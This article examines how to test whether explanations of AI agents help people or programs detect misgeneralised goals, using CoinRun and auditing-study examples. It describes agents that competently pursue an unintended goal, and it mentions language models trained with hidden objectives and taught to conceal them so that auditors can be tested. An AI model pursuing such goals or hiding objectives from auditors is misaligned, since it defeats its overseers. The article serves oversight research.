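# Testing whether explanations of AI agents help people and programs detect wrong goals

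## Wrong goals, explanations, and what it means for an explanation to help

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a computer's file system. Developers often build agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. In most current agents the policy is a neural network with a very large number of weights, and nobody can tell what the agent is aiming at by looking at them. Researchers have therefore developed many ways of explaining agents, and a common argument for this work is that an explanation would let people notice a wrong goal before the agent does harm. If this argument is right, readers who have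 the explanation should judge the agent better than readers who don't, where a reader is any person or program that must judge the agent.

### The agent that runs past the coin

The best-known example of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin. Nothing else earns any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the far end, collecting it only when they happened to run into it.

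The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, so that was the intended goal. The agent's behaviour fits a different goal, moving right, which required the same actions on the training levels. The intended goal and the learned goal require different actions only in certain situations unlike those in training, called shifted states. The agent received reward only for reaching the coin, so checking the reward function would have revealed no mistake.

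This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although the two goals agreed in training. In an ordinary breakdown, the agent loses its competence. Langosco and colleagues also use CoinRun to illustrate an ordinary breakdown in their conference slides. They corrupt the agent's images by changing the contrast, and its skills fail to carry over.

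*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a 3D world. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. When the expert was replaced by a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles well and followed that bot from one wrong sphere to the next, while its reward, which it could observe, fell further below zero. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. The difference between the two failures matters largely because a competent agent with a wrong goal can do worse than a broken one.

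To make the definition exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about an agent's path through an environment. The first is that the path comes from something pursuing a reward function. The second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed table of reactions to what lies in front of it. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward and its paths are more probable under the first hypothesis. In a small grid world, they could calculate both probabilities. They found a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the place where the goal used to be, and a 0.07 probability for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. As they acknowledge, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers mostly watch what the agent does and ask which goal would fit.

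Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count it as capable if a little tuning would make it achieve that goal. Their definition does not require the agent to have an inner representation of its goal or any desire for it. Under this definition, "The agent's goal is to move right" describes a pattern of behaviour across situations, so an explanation that names a goal must be judged by its predictions about that pattern.

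### What the scores leave open

If the coin is on the right in every training level, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right earn identical scores, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere does not necessarily fix this, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves. Suppose the two goals diverge on a share α of the training levels, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops somewhere within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, because such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the others, for an average loss of at most α. For example, if one level in a thousand has a misplaced coin and training gets within one per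 cent of the optimum, it can stop at a policy that never looks for the coin.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which policies the training algorithm tends to find. The CoinRun results are more encouraging on this point. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal. But this fix requires knowing to vary the coin's position, and a designer who knows that already has a good idea of what the wrong goal would be.

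Scores in shifted states also need careful interpretation. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way to wherever an agent is going. The remaining 3.63 points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the standard agent did not seek out the coin but kept moving past it. Detecting the wrong goal required comparing the score with the right baseline and looking at the agent's behaviour, on levels that someone had built with this failure in mind. The hope is that designers could use explanations to decide which levels to build.

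### How training history shapes the learned goal

The CoinRun example covers one agent design with one wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) varied the training systematically to see how the learned goal would change. The agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, for a total of 108 training pipelines. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair. The training did not specify what an agent should do when faced with two objects, some of which had a colour or shape it had never seen.

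The agents' choices were fairly coherent. A single score per object, calculated from three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Salient features drove the preferences. Shape mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second stage gave no reward for them. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature, so swapping the order of the stages could change which goal it pursued.

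Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, each object has a value v = φ · Sw. The vector φ lists the object's features, w holds ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix S, which is the same for all agents, encodes how readily each feature is learned and how much features blur into one another. The modelled probability that an agent goes to a lone object is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Each stage of simulated training moves w in the direction that raises the value of that stage's object. With 57 shared parameters, fitted to 298 agents (the original ones plus others that trained with a distracting second object), the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy was 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage and 87.1% for one that used all the stages but ignored their order, so the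 order effects are real but small.

These are toy mazes, with one network architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the strong influence of shapes may be specific to image-processing networks. Still, the result matters for judging explanations, because people can guess a good deal about an agent's wrong goal from its training history alone, and an explanation has to improve on that guess. For example, someone who learns that the coin was always on the right might well suspect straight away that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal.

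### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense used here, is any account of why an agent acts as it does that someone gives to a reader. Researchers have tested several kinds:

- Rules and trees restate the policy as if-then rules, a decision tree, a short program or a logical formula; one branch for a CoinRun agent might be "if no obstacle is near, move right".
- A saliency map colours in the parts of an image that most influenced the agent's output.
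- Counterfactual images are edited versions of a scene that show what would have to be different for the agent to act differently.
- Videos show the agent in action, often in clips that a person or an algorithm has picked out as informative.
- Readings of a model's internals link patterns of activity inside the network to things a person can name, such as a coin or a buzzsaw.
- Written reasoning is text in which a language model sets out its grounds for an action.

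The form of an explanation matters because a wrong goal can be obvious in one form and invisible in another. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe agents for the video game Pong that had sensible-looking saliency maps but failed to catch the ball when the opponent's paddle was hidden. Delfosse and colleagues found this dependence on the paddle in agents they had built from named concepts and decision trees.

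### Plausibility, fidelity and uplift

An explanation can be good in at least three ways: it can be convincing, accurate or useful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is accurate. Fidelity is how accurately it describes what drives the agent's behaviour, and much of the literature calls this "faithfulness". Uplift measures usefulness, and is the improvement in a reader's judgements when the explanation is added to what the reader already had. The CoinRun agent illustrates that an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others.

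Before anyone had moved the coin, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented an interface for looking inside a CoinRun agent. The interface picked out patterns in one layer of the network, labeled them with terms such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle", and highlighted the objects that raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success. The results were very convincing. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and the interface traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin. Parts of the account also held up under a serious test. When Hilton and colleagues edited the network to blind it to the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other abilities barely changed.

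A reader of that interface would naturally conclude that the agent's goal is to get the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same published network on levels with the coin moved. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, as their own agents had. In a comment on their post, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end. He added that the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the change was bigger than they had assumed. This makes it harder to compare the network's internal features before and after.

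The account "it seeks the coin" may have gone wrong because it described a part of the network that does not directly choose the agent's actions. Agents of this type output both an estimate of how well things are going and a choice of action, and the coin highlighting came from the estimate. The account may also have held only while the coin stayed in its usual place, since the coin generally lost its positive highlighting once jbkjr and Langosco moved it. It is still unclear how much CoinRun agents register the coin at all. jbkjr and Langosco thought the network was sensitive to it in some context-dependent way, whereas Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), studying their own agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. On either view, the account is plausible but has poor fidelity, and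 a reader who believed it would clear an agent that ought to be flagged. The uplift would probably be negative, though jbkjr and Langosco compared the interface with the agent's behaviour and did not test it on readers.

An inaccurate explanation can also help. Suppose the explanation had been "it heads for the wall at the end of the level". This is a reasonable guess that matches the agent's estimate of success, which peaks just before the wall, but it is wrong about the agent's actions. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Still, a reader who believed the explanation would correctly predict that the agent runs past a misplaced coin, and would correctly flag the agent. By contrast, a printout of every weight in the network has perfect fidelity, but hardly anyone could use it to predict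 where the agent will go when the coin moves.

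## How to test whether an explanation improves detection

Uplift is the difference between readers' judgements with an explanation and without it, so measuring it requires an experiment on readers. The researchers first obtain agents whose real goals they know. They choose a task, such as naming an agent's goal or saying whether the agent has a fault, and assign readers to do it with or without the explanation. Then they score the answers and compare the scores from the two conditions.

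Few studies of explanations for agents test them on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which only 16 included user studies. Researchers who do recruit people often just ask them how well they understand the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) objects that such ratings only measure opinions, and calls on researchers to score what people can do with an explanation. This seems clearly right for detecting wrong goals, since a person can feel well informed and still fail to notice that an agent has a wrong goal.

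### Agents with known goals

The experimenter has to know the agent's goal to mark an answer right or wrong, but nobody knows for certain the goal of an agent taken from ordinary use. Researchers therefore create agents for the experiment. They can train agents on different rewards, train them with a misleading cue, hide an input from them, or plant a behaviour in them, though each method makes the test somewhat less realistic.

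The simplest method is to write several reward functions for one game and train an agent on each. Towers and colleagues did this in the video game Ms. Pacman, with goals that ranged from eating dots to losing a life as fast as possible. But a real auditor could find the wrong goal in such an agent by reading its reward function. The agents also behave differently in ordinary play, whereas a misgeneralised goal doesn't show until the situation changes. And as the CoinRun agents show, a reward function does not prove what goal an agent has learned, so it is safer to check the agent's behaviour too. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did this in *GANterfactual-RL* by measuring how many points each agent scored, and how long it survived, over 50 games.

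Training with a misleading cue produced the CoinRun agents. The researchers arrange the training levels so that the intended goal coincides with something easier to learn, and they keep the agents that learned the easier thing. This is the only one of the four methods that produces goal misgeneralisation itself. The cue is still unrealistic, because it is usually single, clean and easy to name, and the researchers chose it knowing what shift would expose it. Training may also produce the intended goal or some mixture of goals, so the researchers have to test every agent in shifted states before labelling it. They must also decide whether to show readers the training levels, which may reveal the wrong goal.

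Hiding an input makes an agent blind to part of its world. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, wanted a Space Invaders agent with a flaw that people couldn't spot by watching it play, which proved hard. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half. With the bullets hidden, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent had learned where they were, and the researchers could not train an agent to play well with the enemies hidden. They finally hid the agent's own ship. An agent like this lacks information but, as far as anyone can tell, has the right goal. Huber and colleagues point out that readers can find such a flaw by looking for an object that the agent ignores, without analysing its strategy.

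Researchers plant behaviours mostly in language models, by training a finished model further on examples of a habit or a hidden objective, often together with examples of concealing it. They then know exactly what the fault is, but the extra training can leave marks that a natural fault would not. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that a planted quirk often shows up inside the model as content that is not in the prompt, such as a secret word the model has learned to keep. An auditor can find the quirk by looking for whatever doesn't belong. The prompt itself caused the behaviours they studied in ordinary conversations, so nothing stood out. A tool could therefore do well on planted faults and badly on natural ones.

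### What the reader has to do

The easiest task to run is predicting the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. The reader sees a scene and an explanation, then picks the soldier's next move from a list (north, south, east, west or attack). The answers are easy to check, but they have little to do with detecting wrong goals. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions on the way to a goal, and any explanation that mentions the next action gives away the answer. When a goal has misgeneralised, the intended goal and the learned one also call for the same moves in training, so a reader could predict every move there without knowing which goal the agent had.

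A better task is to predict what the agent would do if the situation changed. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets a reader do this. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a language model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", and the researchers can check this by asking the model.

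To score an explanation e, Chen and colleagues write a set of changed inputs and drop those for which the explanation implies no particular answer. Call the remaining set C\*. For a changed input x′, let h(x′) be the output the reader infers and o(x′) the output the model actually gives. The precision of the explanation is the share of cases in which the two agree:

precision = (number of x′ in C\* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C\*|

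They also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs in C\*. For a CoinRun agent, "it jumped because there was a saw in front of it" applies to few situations, while "it goes right whatever else is there" applies to nearly all of them. To check that precision could separate good explanations from bad ones, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

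Precision is not yet uplift, because the reader might have guessed just as well unaided. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore have each reader predict the model's answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and subtract:

uplift = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases.

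Hong and Roth's results show how much the uplift, the gain in accuracy from explanations, depends on the reader and on the changed questions. They altered yes/no questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing a key word with a near-synonym or by changing "all" to "some", and used two language models of different strength as readers. The weaker reader gained about 0.30 in accuracy from the explanations and the stronger one about 0.15. On questions that came with extra background facts, the stronger reader scored 62.7% before seeing any explanation, against 40.5% for the weaker one, so it had less to gain. A measured uplift therefore applies only to a particular explanation, reader and set of questions. In a test of goal detection, the changes must also be ones where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior, as moving the coin would and repainting the background probably wouldn't.

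It also matters who thinks of the change. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, show people edited inputs and ask them to predict the output, whereas an earlier proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim had people edit the input themselves to try to change the output. Hase and Bansal prefer their version because it is easier to run at scale. But thinking of the right change is much of an auditor's job, and someone who is given the question "what would it do if the coin were on the left?" doesn't have to do that hard part. Gyevnar and Towers include the editing task in their list, but warn that a counterfactual explanation often contains the answer already.

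A single prediction is hard to grade when an agent doesn't always respond to a situation the same way. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) discusses news summaries, where no explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording but a good one can still narrow down the contents. Karvonen and colleagues test predictions about rates. They edit a prompt, sample 30 responses to each version, and give the reader a claim that the edit changes how often some behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. They also don't have to build a fault into the model, because they need to know only what the edit did, not why the model behaved as it did. They concede that anybody with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result, so success on the test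 has no direct use. They value it as a proxy for harder questions that can't be answered by editing a prompt.

In goal identification, the reader picks the agent's goal from a list. The soldier's goal might be to protect the villager, to kill only skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. With four options, a guess will be right 25% of the time. The list includes the right answer, but with a real agent the difficulty is often that nobody has thought of the right answer. An option can also be too easy to identify. In the Ms. Pacman study, losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign in one of the explanations was enough to identify it. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but they know of no objective method for determining an agent's true sub-goal.

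Olson and colleagues asked participants which of two agents had a malfunction, a task that needs no list of goals. Participants can solve it by noticing something the researchers never thought of. But they know that exactly one agent is flawed, and they can compare it with a sound one. In practice, an auditor usually has only one agent, with no sound one for comparison, and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

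In another kind of test, the reader gets an agent that may or may not be sound and reports whatever seems wrong with it, without being told what fault to look for. Auditing games with language models come closest to this. The answers are hard to score, since someone has to decide whether "it's attracted to the edge of the screen" counts as finding that the agent runs right, and that person shouldn't know whether the reader had the explanation. A reader who lists twenty suspicions will also hit on the truth fairly often, so the scoring has to penalise wrong suspicions. Successes also need to be compared with what can be found without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a tool for reading a model's internals had led researchers to the cause of some odd behaviour. They report that in every case a language model could guess the cause from a description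 of the behaviour alone.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A good compromise is to show readers one agent at a time, some with wrong goals and some sound, and ask whether they would flag it. Readers can also name the goal they suspect. Each reader's flags give a hit rate, which is the share of agents with wrong goals that the reader flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of sound agents that the reader flags.

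A hit rate or a false-alarm rate means little on its own. In the task described in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), people judged whether a robot arm was about to collide with something. Someone who always answers "yes" catches every collision but also raises every possible false alarm. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say "yes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs, and it works equally well for detecting wrong goals.

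The theory assumes that every agent gives the reader some amount of evidence that its goal is wrong, and that the reader flags the agent when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Agents with wrong goals produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. The distance between their averages, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity d′. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates for two normal distributions of equal spread:

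d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(20%) = −0.84. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag. An explanation that helps detection should raise d′, while one that only makes readers more suspicious or more trusting changes c.

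Suppose that readers without an explanation flag 50% of the agents with wrong goals and 20% of the sound ones. An alarming explanation, full of warnings that would fit any agent, leads them to flag more of both. An informative explanation leads them to flag more of the agents with wrong goals without flagging more of the sound ones.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy, half the agents bad | Share of flagged agents that are bad, 5% bad |
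|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 65% | 11.6% |
| Alarming explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 65% | 8.4% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80% | 17.4% |

The alarming explanation raises the hit rate by 20 points, but it doesn't improve accuracy on a test where half the agents are bad, and it slightly lowers d′. Reporting only the hit rate would therefore make the explanation look helpful when it isn't. Readers with no explanation could do slightly better than readers given the alarming one just by lowering their threshold for calling an agent bad. With a d′ of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 40%, they would catch 72% of the bad agents.

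The last column covers use outside the laboratory, where bad agents are presumably much rarer than in a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have wrong goals. Without an explanation, readers flag 25 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 sound agents, so 25 of 215 flags are correct, or 11.6%. With the alarming explanation, 35 of 415 flags are correct. Readers catch ten more bad agents but raise 190 more false alarms. With the informative explanation, 40 of 230 flags are correct. Even then, more than four out of five flagged agents are sound, so a flagged agent needs further investigation before anyone concludes that it has a wrong goal. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure at this base rate, because someone who never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

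Whether catching ten more bad agents justifies 190 more false alarms depends on how much harm each missed agent and each false alarm does. If a missed agent could do enormous harm, the lower threshold may be right, but telling readers to be more suspicious would lower it with less effort. Explanations can also raise the threshold, and people who check logical specifications of an agent's behaviour lean towards approving them. A reassuring explanation reduces both hits and false alarms, which would look like an improvement in a test with mostly sound agents.

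If a reader flags every bad agent, d′ can't be calculated without a correction, because z(100%) is infinite. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which scored how well people told an AI from a human, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and does the same for false alarms. With this correction, a perfect reader of four bad and four sound agents gets a d′ of 2.56, and a perfect reader of twenty of each gets 3.96. The number of agents per reader should therefore be the same in every condition. Calculating d′ separately for each reader can also show whether an average close to chance hides a few people who are good at the task, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did. A small difference, such as that between 0.84 and 0.78, shouldn't carry much weight, because it could arise from evidence that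 doesn't exactly follow two normal curves.

The theory also makes it possible to compare scores from different tasks. A reader who must pick the flawed agent from a pair can compare the evidence from the two, and will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. For a d′ of 0.84, this is 72%. The same reader would score 65% on single agents with the threshold from the example, so the higher score on pairs does not indicate greater skill.

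### Conditions and controls

A fair comparison requires that readers differ only in whether they see the explanation. In the basic control condition, readers see the agent's behaviour but no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend this control for every study, partly because it shows whether people do better than chance without help. The Ms. Pacman study had no such control and compared its explanations with random guessing. Readers can beat random guessing just by watching the agent, so a score above chance does not show that the explanation helped.

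Researchers can assign each condition to a different group, or have the same people answer first without the explanation and then with it. The second design removes differences between people, but it also gives everyone a second try. Olson and colleagues' participants watched a game by each agent, answered, worked through 20 screenshots with explanations, looked at a chart of their own responses, and answered again. No group did all this without explanations, so the change between the two answers combines the effects of the explanations and the extra work. The comparison between the study's two kinds of explanation is less confounded, because both groups went through the same steps.

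When a study compares separate groups of about 30 people, random assignment can leave the groups noticeably different. In Huber and colleagues' study, 40% of the control group were women, against 26% of the group with the new explanations, which also had a more favourable attitude to AI. Exclusions can add to such differences. Huber and colleagues dropped people who had not looked at any of the explanations, a rule that could not apply to the control group. After exclusions, the control group had 30 people and the group with the new explanations had 23. If the people who skipped the explanations were also less careful, some of the remaining difference between the groups reflects how careful the participants were. Excluding people by a rule that applies equally to every group, such as failing a quiz given before the explanations appear, avoids this.

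#### Dummy explanations

Readers may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*, describe a study in which people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a reason, even if the reason contained no information. They found that most studies of AI explanations use a control without any explanation, and they discuss a proposal to use a dummy explanation, either empty or random, instead. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will leave people more satisfied than none, so scoring higher than a control group without explanations proves little. This objection applies mainly to satisfaction ratings. A test that measures detection still needs a condition without explanations, and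 a dummy condition shows whether the explanation's content made the difference. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which dummy explanations raised people's agreement with a classifier or led them to trust it when they should not have.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows why the extra condition is useful. Readers estimated the size of a prediction model's error from the model's inputs and some scores of how much each input mattered. Some also received a written explanation of the case, and others a text that a language model had written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and the differences were well within chance. Readers were clearly more confident with the right text than with none. They were also more confident with the wrong text, though that difference just missed statistical significance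 (p = 0.051), and confidence did not differ detectably between the two texts. Without the wrong text for comparison, a researcher might have taken the rise in confidence as a sign that readers had learned something about the case.

In a test of goal detection, using another agent's explanation as a control is risky because it may be false. If a reader is told "it seeks the coin" about an agent that runs to the right, the false explanation will make a real one look good by comparison. It is better to include both a text with no information about the goal, to isolate the effect of having something to read, and a text with wrong information, to show how far readers can be misled.

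#### Time, information and sound agents

An explanation often includes extra evidence about the agent. For example, a video of the agent in unusual situations shows more of its behavior, so the control group should get a similar amount of footage from situations that nobody selected. Huber and colleagues handled this well by showing all groups the same five scenes and the agent's action in each, and varying only the counterfactual images. Researchers should also account for time, because twenty minutes of thought may help with or without an explanation. They can fix the time or record it, although Gyevnar and Towers warn that answer times are very noisy.

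Explanation is even harder to separate from evidence when the auditor is an AI. Karvonen and colleagues let their auditor read a model's internal activity but not alter the prompt or the internals. An auditor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. This rule is sensible for isolating what a reading tool contributes, but a real auditor could experiment, so the measured uplift may overstate what the tool adds in practice.

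The test should include sound agents as well as faulty ones. Otherwise researchers can't measure the false alarm rate, and an explanation that made every agent look guilty would get a perfect score. The sound agents should also be tempting to flag. Karvonen and colleagues' false claims were all hypotheses that the investigating model had selected as promising enough to test, so an auditor could not dismiss them at a glance. It would help to include some clumsy agents with the right goal, to see whether readers flag a wrong goal or just bad play. An even split of sound and faulty agents is efficient, and researchers can recalculate the results for a rarer fault, as in the example above. That calculation assumes that readers keep the same threshold for flagging when faults are rare, but they may well become less inclined to flag anything.

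Finally, researchers should ask readers how confident they are and compare their confidence with their accuracy. Among answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. In the Ms. Pacman study, people were generally overconfident. Gyevnar and Towers note that readers with strong false beliefs about an agent can be worse off than readers who had no explanation, and an auditor who is sure that an agent is sound has no reason to keep looking. Confidence ratings can also show how well an auditor separates true claims from false ones. Karvonen and colleagues have their auditor give the probability that a claim is true, then calculate how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. The result is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination, and it doesn't depend on how high a probability the auditor would require before calling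 a claim true.

#### Programs as stand-ins for people

Because people are slow and expensive, researchers sometimes use programs as substitute readers. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, their human readers agreed with one another at 0.504, with the language model GPT-4 at 0.486, and with the older GPT-3 at 0.339. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares programs with people more directly by checking whether explanations that help the program also help human participants on the same task. This check matters more for measuring uplift. A program could agree with people on most answers and still gain nothing from an explanation that helps them. It could also gain much more than a better reader does, as Hong and Roth's weaker reader did.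 If the eventual auditor will be a language model, that model is the right reader to test.

### How many readers and how many agents

Suppose 100 readers each judge 16 agents. Their 1,600 answers carry less information than answers from 1,600 different people would. A reader who has misunderstood the explanation will probably get many of the 16 wrong, and a suspicious reader will flag most of them. If each reader gives m answers, and any two answers by the same reader have a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent ones. With m = 16 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.5, so the 1,600 answers are equivalent to 640 independent ones.

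The correction increases the number of people a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 135 independent answers in each condition. If each reader gives 16 answers, that means nine readers per condition without the correction and 22 with it. Huber and colleagues avoided the need for a correction by giving each person a single total score and comparing the totals. They calculated that they needed 28 people per condition, assuming an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. That is a fairly large effect, so a study of this size could easily miss a smaller one.

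Answers about the same agent also go together, and researchers overlook this more easily. One agent may have an odd habit that gives it away to everybody, or happen to suit a particular explanation. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that test items are a sample just as participants are, because the researcher could have chosen others, and that adding participants does not make up for having too few items. In a design where all readers judge the same agents, the uncertainty in the average uplift is approximately

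variance = σ²(readers)/R + σ²(agents)/A + σ²(rest)/(R × A)

for R readers and A agents, where σ²(readers) and σ²(agents) describe how much the uplift varies from reader to reader and from agent to agent. As R grows, the first and last terms shrink to nothing, but the middle one stays. If the uplift varies between agents with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study with two agents has a standard error of at least 14 points even with a million readers. With 40 agents, the floor is about 3 points. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same ceiling for psychology experiments in general.

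*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) estimated the chance of detecting a known effect in online experiments on how people produce words. The chance exceeded 80% with 45 participants and 90 items, or with 55 to 60 participants and 40 items. With 20 items, it stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. Agents take much more work to produce than words, and studies of explanations have used very few of them. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants judged the same two agents, and the 1,600 answers in the Ms. Pacman study concerned four agents, one for each goal. Such a study can show that an explanation helped people with those agents, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the explanation to work on the next one.

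Researchers who want to generalise to other agents need to test many, preferably from training runs that differ in more than the random seed, since agents from one recipe may behave alike. They can spread these agents over the readers so that nobody has to judge them all, and analyse the answers with a statistical model that has separate terms for readers and agents. If the reader is an AI auditor, thousands of runs of one model are still repeated answers from a single reader, and they provide little evidence about how another model would do. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated their test with auditors from three model families.

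## Checking an explanation against the agent it describes

If readers do no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate but hard to use. An experiment on readers can't show which. Researchers therefore also measure the explanation's fidelity by comparing it directly with the agent. How they do this depends on whether the explanation makes predictions of its own.

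### Agreement on actions

A decision tree or a set of if-then rules can be run like an agent: it takes a state and returns an action. For explanations of this kind, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe fidelity as the accuracy with which the explanation reproduces the original model's decisions. Let π(s) be the agent's action in state s, e(s) the action that the explanation predicts, and D a distribution of states. Then

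fidelity of e on D = probability that e(s) = π(s), for s drawn from D

In practice, researchers sample states from D and count the matches. The same explanation can have a very different fidelity on another distribution, so the number means little unless they also report D. The easiest states to collect are those the agent visits in training, but in those states a misgeneralised goal and the intended one lead to the same actions.

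Suppose that "go to the coin" and "go right" are two possible explanations of an agent like the one in CoinRun, and that, in this invented example, each matches the agent's action in 98% of training states. In levels where the coin has been moved, "go to the coin" matches in 30% of states and "go right" in 95%. A researcher who wants a varied test might pool the two kinds of state, taking 5% of them from levels with a moved coin. "Go to the coin" then scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30% = 94.6%, and "go right" scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 95% = 97.9%.

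| States in the test | "Go to the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Training states | 98% | 98% |
| Moved-coin states | 30% | 95% |
| Pool with 5% moved-coin states | 94.6% | 97.9% |

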